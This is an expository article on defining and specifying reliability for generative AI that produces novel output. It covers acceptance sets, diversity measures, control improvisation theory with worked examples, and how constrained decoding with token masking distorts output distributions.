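# Specifying reliability for generative systems meant to produce novel output

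## What can reliability mean when no single output is the right one?

A generative system is a computer program that produces new material, such as text, images, music, computer code or designs for molecules. Most current systems learn from many examples and then produce each output partly by chance, so the same request can give a different result each time. People use some of these systems to look up facts or carry out routine tasks, where one answer is right and the others are wrong. They also use them hoping for something they did not foresee, such as a story, a melody, a proof or an idea for an experiment. In both cases they want to know whether they can rely on the system. That question is hard even to phrase for a system that writes stories, because there is no single right story to check its output against.

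### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineering has a settled definition of reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes it from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Something is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions. This definition can be applied only after someone has specified what is required. For a pump, the requirement might be forty litres a minute, which a meter can check.

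Earlier NIST drafts built a requirement into the definition itself. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) called a model reliable if small changes in its input made little difference to its output. The framework's initial draft, which NIST circulated in March 2022, made reliability a matter of whether a model "consistently generates the same results" within acceptable statistical error. A program that told a new story at each request would fail by the 2022 wording. By the 2023 wording it fails only if somebody required the same story. (NIST is now revising the framework again.)

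Supplying the requirement is the hard part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs and conditions it covers) and evidence. They list the lack of an agreed definition of failure first among the field's challenges. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reach much the same view of AI agents, systems that act through software tools. The classical formula for reliability, the probability of running without failure, assumes a single definition of failure and a known distribution of demands, and neither exists yet for agents.

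Even when engineers specify an intended function for generative AI, they may leave out novelty. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) defines the function as producing trustworthy, factual, safe and contextually appropriate output that stays stable at scale. A story generator could meet all these criteria by producing the same harmless story every time.

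### What people want from creative output

Psychologists who study creativity mostly use what they call the standard definition. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) gives its two requirements as originality and effectiveness. Other writers use "novelty" instead of "originality", and "value", "utility" or "appropriateness" instead of "effectiveness". In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise, defining creativity as a capacity to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable".

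Novelty alone is easy to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters may be new, but it is still worthless. Surprise is harder to specify than novelty or value because Boden ties it to the process that produced the idea, which the output alone does not reveal.

Novelty also needs a point of comparison. Boden distinguishes what is new in all of history from what is new to its creator. Calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz developed it first. A specification for a machine has to make this choice explicit, so novelty here means difference from a stated body of earlier work, under a stated measure of similarity. Novelty probably comes in degrees, as Brainard suggests in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, because a sentence can be more or less like earlier ones.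 Someone therefore has to choose both a measure and a threshold, and either choice can be disputed.

### Two tests that stop working

Suppose a parent asks a system for a story of at most 500 words that is set in a lighthouse and suits an eight-year-old. The request has three fixed requirements. A computer can count the words, any reader can confirm the setting, and deciding whether the story suits an eight-year-old takes some judgement. Many different stories could meet these requirements, whereas a question such as "What is the fastest land animal?" has one right answer.

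The usual way to test an answer is to compare it with a reference. NIST's chapter similarly defines accuracy as closeness to true values or to values that people accept as true. For the animal question the reference is "the cheetah", and any other animal is an error. A tester could write a model lighthouse story and score outputs by their closeness to it, but a better story with a different plot would lose marks and a copy would get full marks. Communications of the ACM's *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, an opinion column, makes the same distinction: people can check a list of capitals against a source of truth, but they can only partly judge the response to "write a poem".

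The other familiar test is repeatability, which checks whether the system gives the same answer when asked again. A changed answer to the animal question is a warning sign, but a parent who asks for a story on a second evening wants a different one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this problem for brainstorming tools, where an agent that gave the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but serve its purpose badly.

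One of their measures, outcome consistency, also works for stories, though. The tester runs each task several times, computes (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the results over tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and three in five give 0.04. The score depends only on whether each run succeeds, so five different lighthouse stories that all meet the three requirements score 1. A system that overruns the word limit every time also scores 1, since it fails consistently, so testers need to count successes as well. The team also measures whether an agent takes similar steps from run to run, but it allows users to leave that component out for open-ended creative work.

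### The acceptance set

Comparing an output with a reference and checking whether its wording repeats both assume that there is one right output. The remedy is to replace that output with the request's acceptance set, which contains every acceptable output, including those nobody has thought of yet. The animal question has one acceptable answer, though its phrasing can vary. The lighthouse request has more acceptable outputs than anyone could write down, but a rule can define the set without listing them, just as "divisible by two" picks out even numbers that no one has ever named. To check whether a story belongs to the set, the parent counts its words, looks for the lighthouse and decides whether the story would frighten a child.

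Let A(x) stand for the acceptance set of request x, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the system answers x with output y. A specification can then contain four kinds of statement:

- Acceptability: the output y belongs to A(x).
- Novelty: y differs by at least a stated amount from every item in a stated collection of earlier work.
- Diversity: outputs that answer the same request differ from one another. Ten lighthouse stories might have to contain at least six distinct plots.
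- Failure rate: the total probability of outputs outside A(x) is no higher than a stated figure, say one in a hundred.

A reader can judge whether a single story is acceptable, and also whether it is novel if the earlier work is available for comparison. Diversity and failure rate are properties of the whole distribution P, so a reader can't judge them from one story. One system might return the same excellent and original lighthouse story a thousand times. Each copy is acceptable, and each is novel if the collection of earlier work excludes the system's own output, but there is no diversity. Another system might return a thousand different stories, each copied from a different published book. These stories are diverse and meet the three requirements for acceptability, but none is novel. A third system might be inventive throughout but put a murder in thirty stories out of a thousand, and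 a parent who read only one story would probably notice nothing wrong.

A specification that uses a failure rate must also define when a refusal counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count abstaining as reliable behaviour when a system finds its reasoning incomplete or unsupported. That makes sense for the animal question, but if the rule were applied without limit to stories, a system that declined every request would have a perfect record.

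### How much variation a task tolerates

Many requests fall between the cheetah and lighthouse examples, leaving some parts of the response free and others fixed. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests to language models into eight types, according to what a user would see as a meaningful difference between two responses.

| Type of request | Example | What may usefully differ |
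|---|---|---|
| One verifiable answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several verifiable answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with a verifiable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Problem with partly verifiable solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
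| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A gift for Mother's Day | The viewpoint |

To see what happens when a system ignores these differences, the team gave five models 344 prompts and drew five responses to each prompt under each of several methods. Some methods raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and others told the model to be different or diverse. On questions with one correct answer, both approaches produced about two different answers on average, so at least one of the two was wrong. The team then had the model identify the type of request first and prompt itself only for the kind of difference that suits that type. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet went back to giving one answer per factual question,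 while responses to creative requests varied more than before. Five attempts at a maths problem produced two or three distinct methods.

The method depends on the model recognising the type correctly. The commercial models did so about 85% of the time, and the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only about half the time. A test with 22 annotators supports the idea that the types match what people notice. The annotators compared 105 pairs of responses across seven of the eight types. The team left out the eighth, problems with a verifiable solution, because the annotators were not proficient in mathematics. Half of the annotators saw the relevant description of a meaningful difference and half did not, and the majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. The agreement is strong, but the test was small, with five prompts per type and all the responses from GPT-4o.

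The lighthouse request is for creative writing, but that only partly determines what may vary between outputs. The plot can differ because the request is for a story, while every version must keep to the length limit the parent set.

### Spaces that are too small or too large

A dull storyteller and a system that invents facts look like opposite problems. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, place them on one scale. A model's generation space for a prompt p is the collection of outputs, distinct in meaning, that it could generate. The true space contains all the correct outputs, which makes it the acceptance set under another name. With |G| for size, they write

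|G_m(p)| = |G_t(p)| + ε_m(p),

where G_m is the model's space, G_t the true one and ε_m the error. If the error is negative, the model's space is too small and must miss some acceptable outputs. In a bad case every lighthouse story has the same storm and the same rescued fisherman. Researchers call such confinement to a narrow part of the possible output mode collapse. If the error is positive, the model's space is too large, and some of it must lie outside the acceptance set. For the animal question that means a cheetah on one run and a pronghorn on the next. Plausible output that is false or invalid for the task goes by the name of hallucination.

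Nobody can count either space for an open-ended request, so Yu and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which one is certain to have the larger true space. For example, there are more possible emails than possible emails to Dan, and more things that are not poems about the moon than things that are. The researchers built 9,300 such pairs in six ways, including adding requirements to a request, joining several requests with "or", and lengthening a list of options from which the model must choose. They then checked how often each of eight candidate measures of a model's generation space gave the larger value to the prompt with the larger true space, which guessing would do half the time.

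The best results came from two variants of EigenScore, a measure that other researchers had designed to detect hallucination. It turns each of several sampled outputs (ten in this study) into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how widely the lists spread. Across five models, the two variants ordered between 59% and 75% of pairs correctly. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, ordered between 40% and 60% correctly. Using a larger model did not help. The smallest of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the one with 8 billion on seven of the eight measures.

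The models were small even for 2025, so the result about size may not apply to the largest systems. The method is also partly circular, because the team chose the best measure by assuming that each model's space roughly follows the true one, then used the same scores to judge which models follow it best. A score of 60% could reflect a poor measure or a poorly calibrated model, and the test cannot fully separate the two.

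The size of a generation space also doesn't measure what the outputs contain, as Yu and colleagues point out. A model that always names the same wrong animal has a generation space of exactly the right size. Likewise, a model could have a suitably large range of lighthouse stories that are all too frightening for a child. A generation space that matches the acceptance set in size can therefore still contain outputs that fall outside that set.

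A wide spread can also come from the request rather than a fault in the system. On 1,740 prompts that other researchers had sorted by whether they called for clarification, one EigenScore variant was higher on average for the ambiguous prompts in all five models. Stories will spread out when the parent asking for a lighthouse story deliberately leaves the plot open. They will also spread out when a parent forgets to mention the child's age, which leaves it unclear what is suitable, but only in that case should the system have asked a question first.

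### Is reliability the wrong standard for creative work?

The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that someone who makes a thing creatively cannot know precisely beforehand both the end and the means. Brainard illustrates this with two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a library plan exactly. The other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes, and only she has been creative. On this view, simply following a complete plan is not creative work.

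Boden's account of creativity adds support by distinguishing work that explores what existing rules allow from transformational work, which changes the rules. Schoenberg wrote atonal music by dropping the rule that a piece begins and ends in its home key, and Lobachevsky and others reached non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth postulate. A checker that enforced the old rules would have rejected both. *E.A.R.T.H* (2025) applies this idea to machines, treating their errors, such as incongruous meanings and unexpected metaphors, as raw material because many of them resemble the features that lead people to call a work creative.

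The case is weaker against a set of requirements than against a plan. Gaut's principle excludes precise knowledge of both end and means, and three requirements for a lighthouse story fix neither the characters nor the ending. The carpenter who improvised had still set out to build a dollhouse, and a customer who had ordered one could fairly have complained about getting a birdcage. Even a request for a poem has requirements. The result must at least be a poem, and it may also have to be in French or fit on a card. The column in Communications of the ACM describes three possible results of the prompt "draw like Dürer". A drawing with none of Dürer's style fails to meet the request, an exact copy of a Dürer meets it but adds nothing, and an original drawing in his style is what most people would hope for. Productive errors also have to meet a standard, since the process in *E.A.R.T.H* uses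 human feedback as the final measure of creative value, and an error counts as a success only if it passes that judgment.

Gaut denies that someone is creative if they knock over some paints that happen to spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture, because the picture was pure luck. Pearson and colleagues, who disagree with Gaut about whether creativity requires conscious intention, explain creativity as an ability to produce novel, valuable and surprising things. Repeated success is much better evidence of such an ability than one lucky canvas, and it is close to what an engineer means by reliability.

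How strict the reliability requirements should be depends on whether a person reviews the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent suggestions are merely annoying when a person reviews them before acting. A novelist who wants odd ideas can accept a failure rate that would be intolerable in an app that reads unreviewed stories to children.

Part of the objection remains. Philosophers dispute whether a creative thing must have any value, and Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that it need not. A story can therefore be creative and unacceptable, or acceptable and quite uncreative, so meeting a specification of the kind described here does not establish that a story is creative. The acceptance set also excludes a 560-word story that is better for its extra length, along with all the bad stories of that length. The parent could read the better story and raise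 the limit, but a system that reliably kept to 500 words would never have produced it.

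## How can a specification demand both acceptable and varied output?

A specification can require more than any system could deliver. If only three stories meet a parent's requirements, nobody can tell the child a different one every night for a week. The parent has to relax the requirements or allow repeats. When the set of acceptable outputs is larger, the conflict is harder to see, so it helps to be able to calculate whether there is one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how to do this while writing programs that improvise jazz.

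### Three requirements from jazz

In *Machine Improvisation with Formal Specifications*, Donzé, Valle and colleagues at Berkeley (2014) wanted a computer to improvise a solo on a given melody and chord progression while obeying stated rules. Earlier programs used a factor oracle, a network of states with one link for each note of the melody and extra links that jump elsewhere in it. Following the note-by-note links replays the melody, and a programmer can make the solo stray further by making jumps more likely. The Berkeley team added rules about rhythm and harmony, but the method still had no formal guarantee.

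Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Control Improvisation*, a team that included David Wessel of Berkeley's music department, turned the task into a mathematical problem. They wanted solos that follow the conventions of the style, that are recognisable variations on the melody without copying it, and that differ from one run to the next. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, extended the work under the same title. In their version, I is the set of outputs that obey the hard rule and a length limit, and A is the part of I that also obeys the soft rule. An improviser is a program that produces each output w with some probability D(w), subject to three constraints:

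- Hard constraint: Pr[w ∈ I] = 1.
- Soft constraint: Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I.

For the lighthouse stories, the hard rule might exclude murders and the soft rule might limit length to 500 words. The permitted failure rate for the acceptance set A is ε. Setting ε = 0.01 allows one story in a hundred to exceed the word limit, but none to include a murder.

The cap ρ stops any output from coming up too often. It also limits repetition between runs, because two independent runs give the same output with probability equal to the sum of D(w)² over all outputs, which cannot exceed ρ. A positive floor λ gives every permitted output some chance of appearing. Engineers may want this in fuzz testing, where they feed the outputs to a program as random inputs to find bugs. A musician doesn't need this, so λ can be zero for music.

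### A worked example

Fremont and colleagues illustrate the constraints with strings of three binary digits. The task is to produce variations on 001. The hard rule forbids two consecutive 1s, which excludes 011, 110 and 111 and leaves five strings. A string satisfies the soft rule if it differs from 001 in at most one place. Of the five, only 000, 001 and 101 do.

Suppose the specification sets ε = 0, ρ = 1/4 and λ = 0. Every output must then be one of the three close strings, and none of the three may have a probability above 1/4. Their probabilities can sum to at most 3/4, but they must sum to 1, so no program can meet this specification.

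There are two ways to repair the specification. Raising ρ to 1/3 lets the three close strings share all the probability, while raising ε to 1/4 lets the missing quarter go to the more distant strings.

| Permitted string | Places where it differs from 001 | Probability if ρ = 1/3 and ε = 0 | Probability if ρ = 1/4 and ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 001 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 101 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
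| 010 | 2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 1/8 |

The team could also have given the whole missing quarter to 100 and none to 010. That would satisfy the specification only if the floor λ is zero.

### Finding conflicts before building anything

The same reasoning works for any specification of this kind. Fremont and colleagues proved that an improviser exists exactly when the sets have suitable sizes. With |I| and |A| for the number of outputs in each set, the conditions are:

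- 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ
- |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ
- |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

Each condition follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. If no output may have a probability above ρ, there must be at least 1/ρ outputs, and if each must have a probability of at least λ, there can be at most 1/λ. The outputs in A must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, with no more than ρ each, so there must be at least (1 − ε)/ρ of them. The outputs outside A may have a total probability of at most ε, with at least λ each, so there can be at most ε/λ of them. When λ is zero, the two upper limits that contain it no longer apply.

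That establishes that the conditions are necessary. To prove that they are also sufficient, the team gave a recipe for an improviser. Start by giving each output outside A the minimum probability λ, and share the rest equally among the outputs in A. If this pushes the outputs in A above ρ, hold them at ρ and spread the remainder over the others. The recipe achieves the lowest failure rate that the other demands allow, which is

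max(1 − ρ|A|, λ(|I| − |A|)).

In the example with ρ = 1/4 and λ = 0, this gives a lowest possible failure rate of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If every permitted string also had to appear at least 15% of the time, 010 and 100 would together make up at least 30% of the output, and the lowest possible failure rate would rise to 0.3.

A designer can also fix ε and find the smallest possible ρ. Fremont describes a demonstration with a surveillance drone that had to visit five locations, never the same one twice in a row and never more than three before recharging. The soft constraint, visiting each location exactly once, had to hold on 80% of runs. The most random improviser possible gave no route a probability above about 1/2000. By the theorem, there must be at least about 2,000 permitted routes, and at least about 1,600 of them must satisfy the soft constraint.

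For the lighthouse stories, ρ = 1/1000 and ε = 1/100 would require a thousand permitted stories, 990 of them acceptable. Far more such stories can be written in English, so the theorem would not rule out this specification. But the stories could still be nearly identical, because two that differ by one comma count as different outputs.

### When the counting becomes too hard

The conditions are simple, but applying them means counting the members of I and A, which can be enormous sets. The difficulty depends on the form of the rules. The 2014 version of the problem had no limit on output length and allowed any rule that a computer can test. Fremont and colleagues proved that no program can decide in every case whether the demands in that version are compatible. The later version limits output length, so both sets are finite, but counting them may still take far too long.

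Counting is easy when the rule is a deterministic finite automaton, a device that reads a string from left to right, keeps a fixed amount of memory and has one possible move for each symbol. To enforce the ban on consecutive 1s, the automaton needs to store only whether the previous digit was a 1. Either digit may follow a 0, but only a 0 may follow a 1. Working backwards from the end of the string, a program can add up the ways to finish from each situation. It finds 5 valid strings of three digits. For a hundred digits, it counts about 9 × 10²⁰ strings with roughly a hundred additions, without listing them.

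The program can use the same totals to pick a permitted string at random, with each equally likely. Three of the five permitted strings begin with 0, so it chooses 0 as the first digit with probability 3/5, then repeats the calculation for the next digit. When both rules are deterministic automata, computing the improviser takes polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

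The method relies on each string having only one route through the automaton. A nondeterministic automaton can have several routes for the same string, so counting routes would count some strings more than once. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matched brackets, have the same difficulty unless they are unambiguous, with only one way to derive each string. Fremont and colleagues worked out which combinations remain manageable:

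| Form of the rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two deterministic automata | Polynomial time |
| One deterministic automaton and one unambiguous grammar | Polynomial time |
| Two unambiguous grammars | #P-hard |
| A nondeterministic automaton or an ambiguous grammar for either rule | #P-hard |
| Deterministic automata with several separate soft constraints | #P-hard |

The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each solution is easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

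Approximation is a partial solution. The designer writes the rules as logical formulas and builds the improviser using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The improviser still obeys the hard constraint and keeps the failure rate within ε, but its bounds on the probability of each output are looser. The cap grows from ρ to ρ(1 + ε)(1 + τ), where τ is the sampling method's tolerance. The method that scaled well in 2017 needed a tolerance above 6.84, so with ε = 0.01 a cap of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 126. The procedure also assumes that the demands are compatible, and checking that is still #P-hard.

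The last row of the table matters for ordinary requests, which often have several soft constraints. Any number of hard constraints can be merged into one that requires them all, but soft constraints cannot be merged this way. If 90% of stories must keep to the word limit and 90% must have a happy ending, as few as 80% might do both. Whether soft constraints are compatible depends on how the sets of outputs that satisfy them overlap, and the number of possible overlaps doubles with each added constraint.

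### Improvising against an opponent

A soloist in a band also has to respond to the other players. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) let the improviser and its environment take turns and required the constraints to hold whatever the environment does.

Their example is a game with a counter that starts at zero. The improviser moves first, and each player in turn raises the counter by one, lowers it by one or leaves it alone, for four moves in all. The counter must stay between −2 and 2, and it must finish at zero or above at least half the time. No sequence of moves may have a probability above 1/2. The improviser can meet these demands by choosing up or down at random on its first move, then steering towards +1 if it went up and −1 if it went down.

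If the cap falls to 1/3, the game becomes impossible. Many sequences finish at zero or above, but the opponent can play so that only one of them remains available, and the soft constraint would force that sequence to have probability 1/2, which is above the cap. Counting all acceptable sequences therefore overstates the improviser's freedom. Fremont and Seshia replaced the size of each set with its width, the number of different sequences the improviser can keep available against any opponent. A program finds the width by working backwards from the end, adding the counts on the improviser's turns and taking the smallest count on the opponent's. The conditions then become W(I) ≥ 1/ρ and W(A) ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ.

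The calculation still takes polynomial time with deterministic automata. For rules in temporal logic, a common language for stating what must happen and when, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding just one safe strategy under such rules is also PSPACE-hard, so in this sense requiring variety adds no difficulty.

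### Measuring variety by entropy

An environment can also be random without being hostile, and capping the probability of each sequence may then not force the improviser to vary its choices. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which chance events alone keep the probability of every complete sequence at or below 1/n, so a controller that always makes the same choices would satisfy the cap.

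They replaced the cap with a minimum for causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the controller's own choices are on average, given only what it has seen so far. A choice between two equally likely actions adds one bit, and a forced move adds nothing. The designer can then plot the highest entropy available at each level of reliability and choose a point on the curve. In the team's test case, a regulator tests how one delivery drone responds to another that is meant to behave unpredictably. On grids of at most seven squares by seven, the program produced controllers that varied their routes while meeting the specification.

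Because entropy is an average, it can be high even when a system produces one output very often. Suppose a system tells the same story half the time and otherwise picks evenly from 2²⁰ (about a million) others. Its entropy is 11 bits, the same as that of a system that picks evenly from 2,048 stories. A child who hears a story every night would notice the difference, because the first system would repeat the same story about every other night. Capping the probability of any one story at 1/1000 would rule that system out.

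### Variety that people would notice

Neither a cap nor an entropy requirement addresses the problem of stories that differ by one comma. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes the same problem for a patrolling robot. The robot can cross one room by a million paths and another by a thousand. If it chooses evenly among the paths, it enters the second room about once in a thousand patrols. An intruder can therefore predict the room almost perfectly, though not the exact path.

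They solve this by giving each output a label, such as the room, and setting a minimum and maximum probability for each label. Separate limits apply to the outputs that share a label. They also replace the soft rule with a limit on average cost, because a rule that accepts every path with a cost of 5 or less treats costs of 6 and 100,000 as equally bad. To find the permitted distribution with the lowest average cost, their method assigns as much probability as the limits allow to the lowest-cost outputs within each label, then to the lowest-cost labels.

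In an experiment with a simulated delivery robot, requiring variety raised the average cost of the robot's routes. The robot had to recharge at one of three stations on a six-by-six map. Without labels, it always used the station that was easiest to reach, and its routes had an average cost of 8.7. When the researchers required each station to have a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise made the routes as random as possible, the average cost rose to 21.4. The increase was that large because the other stations on this map were awkward to reach, so it is a poor guide to other tasks. Computing time is a more general concern. The exact method took more than seven hours on this map with a 64-core machine, and on an eight-by-eight map neither the exact nor the approximate method finished within 24 hours.

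For the lighthouse stories, the label could be the plot. If there were ten equally likely plots, a batch of ten stories would contain at least six different plots about 85% of the time. Guaranteeing six in every batch would therefore take something more, such as a program that records which plots it has already used. Using labels also means someone has to list the kinds of variety in advance. A story with an unforeseen plot would have to be labelled "other", however different it was from the other stories with that label.

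### Limits of the formal approach

All these guarantees depend on rules that a program can apply to a string of symbols, such as a word limit or many of the rules about which notes fit a chord. Constrained decoding also uses such rules, blocking any next token that would break one as a language model writes. But nobody can write "suits an eight-year-old" as a small automaton. A designer might substitute a list of banned words, but the guarantee would then cover only those words, not whether the text would upset the child. The theory also assumes that the acceptance set is given, whereas a system that learns from examples has to infer which outputs belong to it.

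In *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015), Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues tried learning the hard rules from data. Their program switches the lights in an empty house on and off so that it looks occupied. It learned its rules from recordings of real households and had separate soft limits on hourly power use. Nobody in the recordings switched two appliances at exactly the same moment, so the program forbade this. That makes sense for imitating a household, but a story generator that learned its rules this way would reject anything missing from its examples, including the surprises people wanted from it.

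Randomness also does not make an output good. In the basic version of the problem, an output either satisfies the soft rule or does not, so a dull melody and a brilliant one can have the same probability. A strict cap on probability may even lower quality. If a thousand stories meet the requirements and ten of them are excellent, a cap of 1/1000 means that the system can produce an excellent one at most 1% of the time. A cost function could favour the better stories, but somebody would first have to express their quality as a number.

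The constraints also don't require the output to be new. Fremont and colleagues point out that whenever an improviser exists, a nearly trivial one also satisfies the constraints. This program tosses a biased coin to choose between two fixed lists, then picks an item at random from the chosen list. Both lists could consist entirely of published stories.

Designers can add a rule requiring novelty when the earlier work is small enough to write into the rule. With a factor oracle, for example, they can require that some minimum number of the last k moves be jumps, which forces the solo away from the melody. The automaton roughly doubles in size each time k increases by one. The binary example has no such rule, and the improviser in the last column of its table returns the original string, 001, a quarter of the time. If the hard rule also excluded 001, four permitted strings would remain, and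 with ρ still at 1/4, each would need a probability of exactly 1/4. Only two of these, 000 and 101, would satisfy the soft rule, so the lowest possible failure rate would double from a quarter to a half.

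## How are limits enforced during generation, and how do they distort the result?

A control improviser can treat all permitted outputs alike, but a language model is useful because of the probabilities it has learned, which are far higher for a sensible story than for a random string of words. An engineer who adds a rule usually wants to remove the outputs that break it and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. If the model was twice as likely to write one valid story as another, that should still be true once the rule applies.

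Write P(y) for the model's probability of output y, and L for the set of outputs that obey the rule. The distribution that keeps the proportions is

P(y | L) = P(y) / P(L) for every y in L, and zero for everything else,

where P(L) is the total probability of all the valid outputs. This is the target distribution. Each method below reaches it slowly, approximates it or misses it.

### Discarding the failures

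The simplest method is rejection sampling. The model writes freely, a checker examines the finished output, and the model starts again if the output fails. The outputs that pass follow the target distribution exactly, because discarding failures doesn't change the proportions among the rest. Since the checker only judges finished outputs, it can be a person, such as a parent reading a story, or a program that counts words.

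On average this takes 1/P(L) attempts. If nine lighthouse stories in ten keep to the word limit, the average is barely more than one attempt, but strict rules can require far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 scripts obeyed the required grammar, which suggests an average of about 250 attempts per valid script. Because there were only two successes, the result is consistent with any average from about 70 to 2,000. A stronger model would probably pass more often, but no fixed number of attempts is certain to produce a valid script.

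### Blocking invalid tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one of them. Token masking, the usual form of constrained decoding, acts just before the draw. A parser tracks the text's position in the grammar and works out which tokens leave a valid ending possible. The software then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

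Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking makes every finished output obey the grammar. The mask allows a token only if the text can still be completed validly, and it allows the end marker only once the text is valid. The proof doesn't cover text that the system cuts off before the end marker. Masking adds little running time, and popular tools such as XGrammar and Outlines use it.

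The 500-word limit on the lighthouse story shows the drawback of masking. Masking would change nothing for the first 500 words and then allow only the end marker. A story that opened at the pace of a novel would stop mid-plot and still satisfy the limit.

### A worked example with seventeen strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to calculate the distortion by hand. The outputs are strings of five binary digits. A string that begins with 1 may continue in any way, but a string that begins with 0 must be 00000, so there are 16 + 1 = 17 valid strings. The model chooses every digit with even odds, which gives each of the 32 possible strings probability 1/32. The target distribution therefore gives each valid string probability (1/32) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17.

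With masking, 0 and 1 each keep their probability of 1/2 at the first step, because both can begin a valid string. After a 0, the mask allows only 0 at each of the four remaining steps, so 00000 has probability 1/2. After a 1, the mask blocks nothing, so each of the 16 strings that start with 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32.

Every output is valid, but 00000 appears 8.5 times as often as it would under the target distribution. Two independent runs would give the same string about 27% of the time, compared with 6% under that distribution.

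### The missing factor

Masking takes account of whether a valid ending is possible after a token, but not of how probable one is. Bayes' rule supplies the missing factor. If s is the text so far and t a candidate for the next token, then

P(t | s, L) = P(t | s) × P(L | s, t) / P(L | s).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the right procedure is to multiply each token's probability by P(L | s, t), the chance that the unconstrained model would finish validly after that token, and then rescale. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this chance "future validity" in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*.

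In the example, a string that starts with 0 is valid only if the model picks 0 four more times, which has a chance of 1/16. A string that starts with 1 is certain to be valid. Multiplying each chance by the model's probability of picking that first symbol gives 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. The 16 strings that start with 1 share the 16/17 equally, so each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/17. The improviser that chose 0 with probability 3/5 did the same calculation with equal weights.

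Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact at a given step only if all the allowed tokens have the same future validity. This condition often roughly holds for loose formats but fails for nested ones. They measured the error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For strings of up to 16 brackets nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996 with Qwen3-8B. This is an extreme case, since the model had about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a valid string unaided. For small sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON, a common data format, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

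Masking also skewed the output toward longer strings in a test on the same bracket grammar. Masked strings averaged 5.85 symbols, while the target average was 2.77. Opening another bracket makes a valid ending less likely, and masking does not account for this.

Calculating future validity exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. For general context-free grammars, this is #P-hard even if the model draws each token independently of the preceding text. Letting the model write trial continuations can provide an estimate. With eight trials per candidate token, Nie and colleagues reduced the distance in a bracket test from 0.418 to 0.018, but this took about 86 model runs per token.

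### Learning the correction in advance

Özgü and colleagues moved most of this work to a single training stage. Their method, SHIM, uses two things that masking software already tracks, the current position in the grammar and how much of the current symbol the model has written. If the model has written "bv" in their formula language, for instance, this information narrows the possible continuations to three operators.

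For each grammar, the team drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and ran them through the parser, recording the parser's state at every token and whether the finished output was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. It never restores a blocked token, so the guarantee of masking still holds.

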